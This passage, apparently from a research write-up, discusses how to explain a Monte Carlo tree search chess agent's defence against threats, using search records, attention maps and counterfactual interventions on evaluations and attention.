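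A search tree can only show a threat that the search explored. Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025) point out in *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* that Monte Carlo tree search is highly selective and can miss crucial moves. If an agent fails to defend, its search record may therefore contain no sign of danger, and a separate solver would have to establish what the opponent threatened.

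An explanation of a successful defence should include the line that follows if the player ignores the threat, how far that line lowered the values of the other moves, and whether the policy already preferred the defence before the search began. A record of the search tree can show that a position had a low value, but not how the network arrived at that value. Attention maps and experiments on attention could help explain this.

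With 800 evaluated positions, the chess network would produce 800 × 23,040, or about 18.4 million, attention maps, too many for a researcher to inspect. Instead, the researcher could find the evaluation that did most to lower the value of the rejected move, replace it with the estimate from before the threat appeared, and run the search again. If the agent no longer defends, that evaluation was necessary for its choice. The researcher could then cut attention to the threatening pieces in that position and see whether the value estimate rises.
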